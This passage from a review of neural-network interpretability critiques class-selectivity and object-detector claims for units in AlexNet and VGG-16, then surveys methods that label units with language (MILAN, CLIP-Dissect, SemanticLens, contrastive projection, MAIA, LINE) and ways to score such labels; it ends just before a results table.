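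Real units have similar problems. Gale and colleagues tested 2,239 units in AlexNet's second fully connected layer, fc7, and found that 1,487 had an index above 0.9 but only 14 had a purity above 0.9. A unit with a high index for one class can also have a nearly equal index for another. In this layer, the index averaged 0.85 for a unit's best class and 0.83 for its second best. One unit had an index of 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top pictures was "orangutan".

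Many units are inactive for most pictures, which keeps μ(rest) small and the index high for any class with a few strong responses. Martin gives an extreme case from a network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit had an index of 1.0 but an informedness below 0.01, because it was active for very few images of the digit 1 and for no images of other digits.

Morcos and colleagues, who did not present the index as a test for detectors, warn that it is an imperfect measure of the information a unit carries, because a unit with a little information about every class would score low. In their own results, for example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training, lowered the units' class selectivity but raised the mutual information between units and classes, which also counts information about several classes at once.

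Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, chose the index partly because it is differentiable, which let them train networks to have higher or lower selectivity. The index is reasonable for that purpose and for comparing whole networks, but it is poor evidence that a particular unit detects a particular class.

### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues applied all five measures to AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They tested 233 units from the last convolutional layer, 2,738 from the first fully connected layer (fc6), and 2,239 from the second (fc7). To approximate Zhou and colleagues' criterion, they took each unit's top 60 photographs and calculated the share that belonged to the most common class.

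No unit was localist. The best unit by coverage at perfect purity was in fc7 and favoured Monarch butterflies. Its purity was 0.97 and its index 0.90, but only 8% of the Monarch photographs ranked above all photographs of other classes. Across units, the index correlated weakly with purity (0.38) and even more weakly with maximum informedness (0.14).

Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6, written fc6.1199, which also favours Monarchs:

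| Measurement | Result for fc6.1199 |
|---|---|
| Purity of the top 60 | 0.98 (59 of 60 are Monarchs) |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Monarchs among the top 60 | 59 of 1,241 |
| Monarchs with a response of zero | 72 of 1,241 |

By the 75% criterion, this unit is an excellent Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues disagree because its responses to Monarchs are spread over its entire range, from 0 to 95. An index of 0.92 also means that its mean response to Monarchs is only 24 times its mean response to other photographs, which outnumber Monarchs by 580 to 1. About 96% of the unit's total activation therefore comes from photographs that AlexNet correctly classified as something else.

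The 5% coverage that Gale and colleagues point out for a threshold at the top 60 follows from the choice of 60 and does not count against the unit. Even a perfectly localist unit could have no more than 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs in its top 60, which is also 5%. However, one of this unit's top 60 is not a Monarch, so its coverage at perfect purity must be below 5%, while a localist unit's would be 100%. That does count against the unit, as do the 72 Monarchs with no response, which no threshold above zero can recover.

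Coverage at perfect purity also has a weakness, because a single photograph out of 720,295 can sharply lower it. If a photograph labelled as a flower also contains a Monarch butterfly, a correct response to the butterfly counts as an error. Gale and colleagues therefore also measured coverage at 95% purity, which tolerates a few such cases, and found a similar pattern.

### How much of the false-alarm figure follows from rarity

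Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold with the highest informedness, more than 99% of the photographs that activate fc6.1199 are false alarms, meaning they do not show Monarchs. The figure is also above 99% for the unit with the highest informedness of all, another Monarch unit with a score of 0.91. The lowest figure for any unit was 96%.

Gale and colleagues define the "false alarm rate" as the share of photographs outside the class that pass the threshold, but they report the share of photographs above the threshold that are outside the class. The two can differ greatly when the class is rare, as with the airplane unit in VGG-16.

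Suppose a threshold passes 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other photographs, which gives an informedness of 0.82, the same as that of fc6.1199. Then

- 0.90 × 1,241 = 1,117 Monarchs pass;
- 0.08 × 720,295 = 57,624 other photographs pass;
- the others make up 57,624/58,741, or 98%, of everything above the threshold.

If the dataset had as many Monarchs as other photographs, only 8% of the photographs passed by the same unit at the same threshold would show something other than a Monarch. The actual figure is 98%, almost entirely because only one photograph in 581 shows a Monarch. To lower it to 50% while still passing 90% of Monarchs, the unit would have to reject 99.84% of all other photographs.

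The reported figures are also slightly too high. Because 72 Monarchs give no response, coverage can be at most 94% for fc6.1199. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12% of other photographs can then pass, so non-Monarchs make up at most 98.7%. The same reasoning gives a limit of 98.1% for the other unit. The small size of these corrections confirms that the share of non-Monarchs follows almost entirely from the informedness score and the rarity of the class.

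The choice of threshold adds to the effect. Informedness gives equal weight to missing 1% of Monarchs (12 photographs) and wrongly including 1% of the other photographs (7,203). It therefore favours a low threshold when the class is rare. Someone using this unit to find Monarchs would set a higher threshold and accept more misses.

The false alarms are still real. AlexNet has to pick one class out of 1,000, and a unit that is wrong 98% of the time at a given level of activity cannot make that decision alone. Whether anyone should have expected it to is a separate question.

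### Buses and generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, in VGG-16 and in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They used 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, 100,000 in all. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the photographs show buses. Three units had the highest IoU for "bus" in their networks:

| Network and training data | IoU | Mean response to buses | Mean response to others | Index | Purity of the top 100 |
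|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

All three units respond more to buses than to other things on average, but the third has no bus among its 100 strongest responses. Of the 49 bus units that Gale and colleagues tested, none reached a purity of 0.6, so none would meet the 75% criterion. This is a serious problem for the label "bus detector", and it shows that a passing IoU implies little about a unit's strongest responses on a different dataset.

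Rarity also matters for the VGG-16 unit, however. Buses make up 0.3% of the photographs but 53% of the unit's top 100, 177 times their share of the dataset. The test is also stricter than Network Dissection, which produced the unit's label by comparing regions within pictures. ImageNet labels only one thing per photograph, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm. A unit for large boxy vehicles would also score poorly, because lorries and trams have their own classes.

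In another experiment, Gale and colleagues used activation maximisation with an image generator, which keeps the results fairly realistic, to make 100 pictures for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet. Five or six people looked at each unit's set and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matched the class of the most activating photograph |
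|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

People consistently saw an object for fewer than 5% of the hidden units, and that object was usually not the one in the photograph that activated the unit most. The index predicted what people saw even less well. For one convolutional unit, everyone saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

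The output layer serves as a control because each of its units was trained to respond to one class. People consistently saw an object for only 59% of these units, so the method misses about two in five units that should pass. The true share of hidden units with a recognisable object may therefore be somewhat above 5%, but it is unlikely to be close to the share in the output layer.

### Are there object detectors?

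Gale and colleagues accept that whether a unit counts as an object detector depends on how the term is defined. At one extreme, a detector would have to be a grandmother cell with perfect coverage and specificity. They also offer a more moderate standard, under which a unit should have more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms, at some threshold.

The second half of that standard could compare either rates or numbers of photographs. If it compares rates, fc6.1199 passes easily, because its informedness of 0.82 means that at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other photographs are above the threshold. If it compares numbers, the unit fails by a wide margin at that threshold, though it might pass at a higher one. Gale and colleagues report coverage at purities of 95% and 100%, and purity at the low threshold that informedness selects. The moderate standard needs coverage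 and purity both above 50% at the same threshold, which lies somewhere between the ones they report.

A more basic objection is that ImageNet's classes may be narrower than the kind of object a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to every dog and to nothing else, in a dataset where 100 of 1,000 equally large classes are breeds of dog. For "pug", its coverage is 1 and its specificity is 0.90, so its informedness is 0.90. But 99% of the photographs above the threshold show other breeds, and pugs may be a small minority of the top 60. These scores are close to those of Gale and colleagues' best unit, even though this unit detects dogs perfectly. Their AlexNet results are therefore evidence against detectors for ImageNet's classes, but much weaker evidence against detectors for broader kinds of object, which Zhou and colleagues' workers were free to name.

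The objection is weaker against the rest of the study. The bus test combined three classes, and the people who looked at generated pictures were told to use simple names, such as "fish" instead of "goldfish". There is also no sign that the Monarch units respond to a broader category that people would recognise. Gale and colleagues think the units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class.

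Martin objects to cut-offs on both sides of the dispute. The standard for a detector went from a purity of 0.75 in one study to an IoU of 0.04 in the next. Bowers and his colleagues measured how far the least active member of a class is above the most active non-member, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in different papers required a gap of 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 before they called a unit localist. Martin tested 9,547 units from 78 small networks and found no natural break at any such value:

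| Task | Units | Purity above 0.75 | One class entirely above the rest | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three species of iris, from four measurements | 4,194 | 97% | 67% | 2% |
| Ten handwritten digits | 3,529 | 40% | under 1% | none |
| Ten kinds of clothing | 1,824 | 32% | under 1% | none |

Martin set the purity threshold at the class size, or at the number of active images if that was smaller, instead of at the top 60. Nearly all or almost none of the iris units are special, depending on the column.

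The iris results also bear on why localist units appear. Bowers and his colleagues argue that recurrent networks need them to hold several words in memory at once, since overlapping patterns for different words could blend ambiguously. Gale and colleagues consider this a possible reason why AlexNet, which processes one picture at a time, has none. But Martin's iris networks also process one flower at a time, and two thirds of their units meet the definition, so an easy task with few classes seems to be enough to produce localist units. When he repeated the word-list experiments, selectivity did not increase with the length of the list.

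The word "detector" can reasonably be used in a weaker sense, for a unit whose activity is evidence that something is present. People call a medical test a test for a disease even if the disease is so rare that most positive results are false. At the threshold that passes 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other photographs, a response is about 11 times as likely for a Monarch as for another photograph. At the top-60 threshold, it is about 34,000 times as likely, though such responses are rare.

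A distributed code can also identify a butterfly by combining weak evidence from several units, none of which can do so alone. The odds that a random photograph shows a Monarch are 1 to 580. One response above the lower threshold raises them to about 1 to 52. If three units with the same rates made their errors independently, responses from all three would raise the odds to about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. Real units' errors are surely correlated, so a network would need more than three to reach that probability.

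Gale and colleagues are right that none of the units they tested is an object detector in the strong sense, meaning a unit that identifies an object class by itself. One misleadingly appeared to be, because its purity in the top 60 was 0.98. Their broader statement that these networks "do not learn object detectors" goes further than the evidence, since it depends on a demanding definition and, for AlexNet, on very narrow classes. A label such as "Monarch unit" is defensible if it comes with a threshold and the coverage and purity at that threshold.

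### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on a recent vision transformer. The closest comparison of measures, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025), still uses VGG-16. It applies four measures of face selectivity to a version trained to recognise both faces and objects. An index with a cut-off of 0.3, which means a response roughly twice as strong to faces as to other things, marked up to 20% of individual neurons as face-selective. The other three measures, which account for the spread of the responses, marked at most 3%.

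For whole channels, the measures ranked differently, and d′ (the difference between the mean responses divided by their spread) now marked the most channels as selective, up to 35%. Pooling with the mean always gave fewer selective channels than pooling with the maximum. But when Lado and Dobs used 96 channels chosen by each measure to tell 100 people's faces apart, all four sets did about equally well. The choice of measure affects which channels count as selective, but it matters less if one only wants a group of channels that carries information about faces.

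The index needs changing for many newer networks because their units can have negative activations. With means of 1 and −0.9, the original formula gives 1.9/0.1 = 19, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) studies convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The paper replaces the means in the denominator with their absolute values, and compares the favoured class with the mean over all classes. This keeps the score within range, but whenever the favoured class has a positive mean and the overall mean is negative, the numerator and denominator are equal and the score is 1, so a unit with means of 0.01 and −0.01 would count as perfectly selective.

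The wider question is still open. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for such units in models that process tables of data, calls it fundamental to both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. For image networks, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a method like Zhou and colleagues' but replaces the online workers with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. The model receives a unit's top pictures with heatmaps and classifies the unit as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. The tests cover recent networks, including image generators and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Because the model receives only the pictures that produce the strongest responses, its classifications provide little evidence about coverage. It would probably classify fc6.1199 as a clean Monarch unit, since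 59 of the unit's top 60 photographs show Monarchs.

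## Describing a unit's selectivity in words

No single label on Network Dissection's list fits a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Extending the list takes a lot of work because someone has to outline each new concept in many pictures.

Since 2022, researchers have developed several methods that describe units in ordinary language. Some write a description from scratch. Others choose from a list of thousands of words, which anyone can extend without labelling pictures. All rely on a second model that connects pictures with language, and its errors can end up in the description.

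### Captioning the preferred regions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, treat the problem as one of writing a caption. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the unit is strongly active. It then searches for the description d that has the highest score for this set of regions E:

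log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The second term favours specific descriptions. For example, "animals" might have a probability of 0.02 for a unit's regions and 0.01 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.01 and 0.0001. With λ = 0, "animals" scores higher. With λ = 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues use, "grass near animals" scores higher, at −2.76 compared with −2.99 for "animals".

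Both probabilities come from networks that have to learn how people describe such regions. Existing caption collections describe one whole picture at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues made their own collection. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, they asked three people to describe the unit's regions, which gave them 60,000 descriptions. For a new unit, the trained captioner produces 50 candidate descriptions and the formula picks one.

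MILAN produced descriptions that no earlier label set contained, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It also made mistakes that a person would not make. It described one unit as "noodle dishes" when the unit's regions included brass instruments, and it described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns". For a unit that responded to crowds, it ignored the marked regions and wrote "athletes".

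Written descriptions let a researcher search a network's units by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues looked for units whose descriptions mention faces or parts of faces. They found 213 in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 142 in networks of the same designs trained on photographs with blurred faces. Blurring therefore reduced the number of face units but didn't eliminate them.

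In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs, half of which had the name of the class printed in a corner. On test photographs with random class names, usually wrong ones, its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN described 300 of 1,024 units with words such as "text" or "letter", and switching off 13 of these raised the accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers didn't use the misleading photographs to decide how many units to switch off. Switching off units without regard to their descriptions raised the accuracy by less than one point, which is evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the units.

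### Matching pictures with words

MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions before it can describe anything, and it may do badly on pictures unlike those that people described. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid this step by using CLIP as it is. CLIP turns any picture or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP-Dissect compares every picture in an unlabelled probing dataset with every word on a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then finds the word that best fits the pictures the unit prefers:

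score(t, k) = Σ log(1 − m(x) + m(x) · p(t | x)) − λ · log p(t)

The sum runs over the pictures x. The weight m(x) is the degree to which x counts as one of unit k's preferred images. It falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The probability p(t | x) is what CLIP assigns to text t when selecting one text from the list for picture x. The last term works as in MILAN, with λ = 1, except that p(t) is the average fit of t to the preferred images of all units in the layer.

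A layer with two units, each with two preferred images, is enough to show the effect. Unit A's preferred images show rooms with lamps, and unit B's show rooms with beds. For simplicity, m is 1 for the preferred images.

| Text | Fit to A's images | Fit to B's images | Average fit | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.085 | log(0.16/0.085) = 0.63 |
| room | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 | log(0.25/0.25) = 0 |

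"Lamp" scores higher than "room" because "room", though a better fit for A's images, fits B's equally well. Setting m slightly below 1 prevents a single odd picture from ruling out a good label. If CLIP gives "lamp" a probability of 0 for one image, the whole product is 0 with m = 1, but with m = 0.97 that image contributes a factor of 0.03.

The choice of formula greatly affects accuracy. When Oikarinen and Weng tested this formula on output units, it found the right class name for 95% of them. Plain cosine similarity between the unit's responses and CLIP's scores found the right name for 16%, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit.

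CLIP-Dissect can name things that the probing dataset doesn't contain. With a set of small pictures that includes no dogs, it correctly labeled 46 of 118 output units for dog breeds and mislabeled the other 72. It also identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A label can therefore depend on CLIP's associations instead of anything visible in the pictures. The method pools each activation map into one number, so it cannot use the position of the response, and its labels are sometimes more abstract than the unit warrants. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen units, they judged the description a good match for 65.5% of them.

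Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the average before they compare anything with text. SemanticLens crops a unit's preferred images to the parts that matter for its response, using Concept Relevance Propagation where the network allows it. It computes an embedding for each crop with a model such as CLIP and averages them into one embedding v(k) for the unit. About 30 images are enough for a stable average on ImageNet. The score for a text is

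score(t, k) = cos(e(t), v(k)) − cos(e₀, v(k))

where e(t) is the embedding of the text, e₀ is the embedding of the sentence template with no concept filled in, and cos is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For a given unit, the subtracted term is the same for every text that uses the template. It therefore cannot change which label wins, although it affects whether the winner passes the threshold for getting a label at all. It matters more in the opposite direction, when a researcher types in a concept and ranks the units by how well they match. Some units would otherwise rank high for almost any text.

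SemanticLens is attractive mainly because it allows this kind of search. Once every unit has an embedding, one can look for units that encode watermarks, for example, or for units in one network that have no counterpart in another. Averaging also removes background details that vary from picture to picture, but it can mix two functions together. The embedding of a unit that responds to both dog heads and car fronts would lie somewhere between the two, and the closest text might describe neither.

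### Weighted sums of concepts

All three methods depend on a small number of preferred images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the network those images account for. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. A unit's top 15 photographs, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% of all photographs for 31%.

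Each of the top 15 photographs has almost nine times the effect of an average photograph. But they make up only 0.03% of the 50,000, which is too few to represent most of what the unit does.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit by a sum that predicts its response to any picture:

predicted response = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows concept c. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression over the whole range of responses finds promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, stopping at ten or when another concept no longer improves the prediction much.

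One unit's description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a picture certainly shows a sled and nothing else on the list, the predicted activation is 1.97. The unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to animals that look like dogs. MILAN or CLIP-Dissect would probably miss these animals, since few of them would be among the images that activate the unit most.

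A sum can represent "grass near animals" only if that phrase is itself on the list of concepts, because each concept adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. A sum of ten concepts is also harder to understand than a short phrase, and it may not be obvious whether the concepts have something in common.

### Similar images that leave the unit quiet

Researchers can correct a label by adding weaker responses, or by choosing pictures that closely resemble the preferred images but don't activate the unit. FALCON, a method from 2023, used such contrastive examples mainly to interpret groups of units. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) applies them to single units.

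Their introductory example is a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the unit's preferred images show a cat in one, and a method that examines only these images may label the unit "cat". For each preferred image, Bouanani and colleagues search the dataset for the picture with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the unit less than average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. They then remove from the first embedding what it shares with the second:

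v = φ⁺ − γ · ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ · φ⁻

Here φ⁺ is the embedding of the preferred image and φ⁻ is the embedding of the similar image, both with length 1. The inner product ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ measures their similarity, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from none of it at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1.

In a simple example with two dimensions, one for cartons and one for cats, the cat in a carton could be (0.6, 0.8) and the cat on a sofa (0, 1). Their inner product is then 0.8.

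| γ | v | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

The label is "cat" without the projection, and applying half of the projection is enough to change it to "carton". To label a real unit, the method sums v over 30 pairs of images, weighting pairs more heavily when their preferred image activates the unit more strongly. It then picks the text whose embedding has the largest inner product with this sum.

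In a similar real case, nearly all of a unit's preferred images show spiders in webs, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Similar images that did not activate it showed spiders and insects without webs, and the projection changed the label to "spider web". The unit's fifth most activating image, a web without a spider, supports the new label. The unit belongs to a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations with a larger set of rarely active units.

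Contrastive examples also help produce candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model nine preferred images of a unit and asked for three concepts they shared. In a second condition, they added nine similar images with weak responses and asked for concepts found only in the first set. For 200 units, this raised the number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. One unit's preferred images showed women in varied settings and its contrastive images mainly showed men, so the new labels mentioned women instead of the activities.

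To compare variants of the method, they generated pictures of each label and measured the unit's mean response as a percentage of its maximum on real photographs:

- For a ResNet-50, the response rose steadily from 28% with γ = 0 to 34% with γ = 1. For units of a sparse autoencoder it peaked at 58% with γ = 0.9.
- Simpler uses of the same pictures helped less. Subtracting the average embedding of the quiet images from that of the preferred ones left the ResNet-50 at 28%, and subtracting the two scores for each label gave 30%.
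- About 30 or 40 pairs worked best. With 100, the projection lost little, while SemanticLens fell from 28% to 24% on the ResNet-50, probably because it gives weaker images the same weight as strong ones.

The projection can remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full projection removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the closest text was "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With partial projection (γ = 0.5), the label was "African elephant".

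Skin images make this problem worse because they look alike. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 units of a sparse autoencoder trained on a model for melanoma detection, using about 25,000 close-up images of skin lesions. The preferred and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair that similar, full projection leaves a vector only 0.28 long (the square root of 1 − 0.96²), so small accidental differences can decide the label.

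With only the names of eight diagnoses as candidates, the labels from full projection had the lowest correlation with the units' responses of any method, 0.12 compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With γ = 0.5 and extra candidates that GPT-5.2 had written from both sets of images, the correlation was 0.25, the highest in the test. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.23 with the same candidates, about one standard error lower, so the medical result is encouraging but weak. One of the better labels was "longitudinal nail streaks", for a unit that several other methods had labelled "trichoscopic close-up". That label describes how the photographer took the picture and applies equally to the contrastive images.

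The best value of γ varied from case to case, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance. They also point out the deeper problem that if a unit responds only to cats in cartons, the contrastive images may again be cats without cartons, and the projection will again give "carton". Distinguishing this unit from one that responds to any carton requires an image of a carton without a cat, and the search for the nearest quiet image does not favor such images.

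### Methods that run their own experiments

A system that can generate images isn't limited to testing a unit on those in a dataset. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a vision-language model tools to select a unit's preferred images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The model forms a hypothesis about the unit, writes code to test it and revises it based on the unit's responses before settling on a description. For the carton unit, it could generate an empty carton and a cat on a lawn and compare the responses. In 2025, Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version based on open-source models.

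This flexibility makes MAIA expensive to run. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes it as impractical for a dictionary of thousands of units and practical only after a selection step has reduced them to a handful. MAIA also depends on a capable model. In tests for *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a first run with GPT-4o gave no description for about 10 units of a ResNet-50 and 20 of a vision transformer. Some other vision-language models could hardly run MAIA, because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images in a long prompt.

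Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, consider such agents too complicated and hard to follow, and replace them with a fixed loop. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Each round then has four steps:

1. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
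3. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's mean response becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept joins the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept to summarise the three best. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label. The language model works only with words and numbers.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. These are the main entries:

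| Round | Concept | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

After "flat surface" failed, the language model tried another feature that the top concepts shared, the use of weights. "Weightlifting" was not among the class names, and it scored well above every concept on the starting list. The unit may still respond to something other than the weights, since pictures of weightlifting usually also show a person and a gym, and a dumbbell alone produces half the response.

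The record also shows two weaknesses of the loop. Three of the ten proposals repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. After round 3, every proposal was about weights or bars, although "pool table" still had the second-highest score. If the unit has a separate response to pool tables, the loop had no way to investigate it. "Table-based exercise" scored lower than either of the concepts it combines, so Zaigrajew and colleagues' view that it captures the unit's broader meaning is doubtful.

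In tests on 100 units in each of six networks, the winning label came from outside the starting vocabulary for an average of 25% of units. So a fixed list, even one as long as ImageNet's, often misses a concept that activates a unit more strongly. But the loop picks the highest of about twenty averages, each based on only five generated pictures, so some of the new labels may have won by luck. A label can also get a stronger response to its generated pictures without being a better description. On three of the six networks, the best label from the starting vocabulary matched the units' responses to real photographs slightly better than LINE's final label did.

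To check units' labels on real photographs, Zaigrajew and colleagues prompted an image-editing model to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's response almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. This is more direct evidence than a generated picture because the original photograph serves as a comparison.

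However, the test often went wrong. Sometimes the editing model failed to remove the object, or changed something unrelated. Some edited pictures had a different resolution from the original, which alone may have lowered the response. For one unit, removing the object from one of six photographs raised the response. Zaigrajew and colleagues accept that when an edit has the wrong effect, they cannot tell whether the problem is the label or the edit. Even when the response drops as expected, the editing itself may have caused some of the drop. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photographs would show how much.

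LINE also depends on what its two models learned in training. For a unit associated with graduation clothes, none of the starting class names was related, and the loop never found the right concept. Medical and satellite images are likely to be harder still, because good generators for them may not exist.

### Descriptions of neurons in the monkey brain

*Letting the neural code speak* applies a similar procedure to monkey neurons in the visual areas V1 and V4. For each neuron, a vision-language model wrote detailed captions for the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and, if the neuron was active at rest, for the 15 with the lowest. The model then condensed each set of captions into a short description. Using captions made it easier to compare many images, which such models do poorly when they process the pictures directly. The V1 descriptions include oriented edges and the spacing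 of stripes, consistent with decades of recordings, although the procedure contains no prior knowledge of V1. The V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron responds most strongly to glossy, round shapes that look like eyes.

An image generator turned each description into new pictures, and the researchers searched for the rotation, size and position that produced the strongest predicted response. For 96.1% of the 205 neurons in V4, the best picture exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Random pictures, adjusted in the same way, did so for 8.8%. This threshold is fairly low, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million natural images also exceed it, but the best picture exceeded the 99th percentile for 84.4% of the neurons. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of those in V1, perhaps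 because an exact angle or stripe width is hard to specify in words.

The responses to these pictures are predictions by the digital twins, as no monkey saw the pictures. The study includes only neurons that the twins predict well, which is 52% of those recorded in V4. The models that wrote the captions, generated the pictures and predicted the responses were also trained on overlapping collections of photographs. Their outputs may therefore match each other better than they would match the animal's responses, and the random pictures control for only part of this.

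## Which scores can tell a right description from a wrong one

If a unit responds to all dogs and nothing else, the description "animal" is too broad and "Dalmatian" is too narrow. Many scores that researchers use to check descriptions detect only one of these errors, so a wrong description can still score very well.

### Comparing two lists

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval, which uses a formula to compare two lists of numbers and return a score. Each list has one entry per image in the probing dataset. The first list holds the unit's activations, and the second records whether the concept is present, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. Dataset labels, human raters or a model such as SigLIP can supply the second list.

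One example uses six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds only to pets has the activation list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The list for the label "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. "Dog" has a purity of 2/3 because two of the three pictures that activate the unit show dogs, and a coverage of 2/2 because both dog pictures activate it.

| Description | Pictures it fits | Of these, pictures that activate the unit | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
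|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

If a unit responds to all pets and nothing else, purity is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, and "dog" matches "pet" on coverage, because every dog activates the unit. IoU is perfect only for "pet", so it distinguishes the right description from the other two.

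Oikarinen and colleagues call purity "recall", while Gale and colleagues call it "precision". Both names are correct, because Gale and colleagues treat the unit's activity as a prediction of the concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. This reversal swaps precision and recall, and it also produces two versions of AUC, the usual one and a reversed one. The reversed one measures whether images that activate the unit strongly get higher concept ratings than the others.

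Showing people a unit's preferred images and asking whether a description fits them measures only purity. Zhou and colleagues used this method for their object detectors, and other researchers checked the labels from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect in much the same way. People could have given equally high ratings to descriptions that were far too broad.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests, both of which start from a unit and its best description. In the missing-labels test, they delete a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, which makes the description too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90%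 of units in each test.

They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. In a separate comparison, they took units whose function is known, mostly output units, and checked whether each score ranked the correct descriptions above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that it always did, and random guessing gives about 0. These are the main results:

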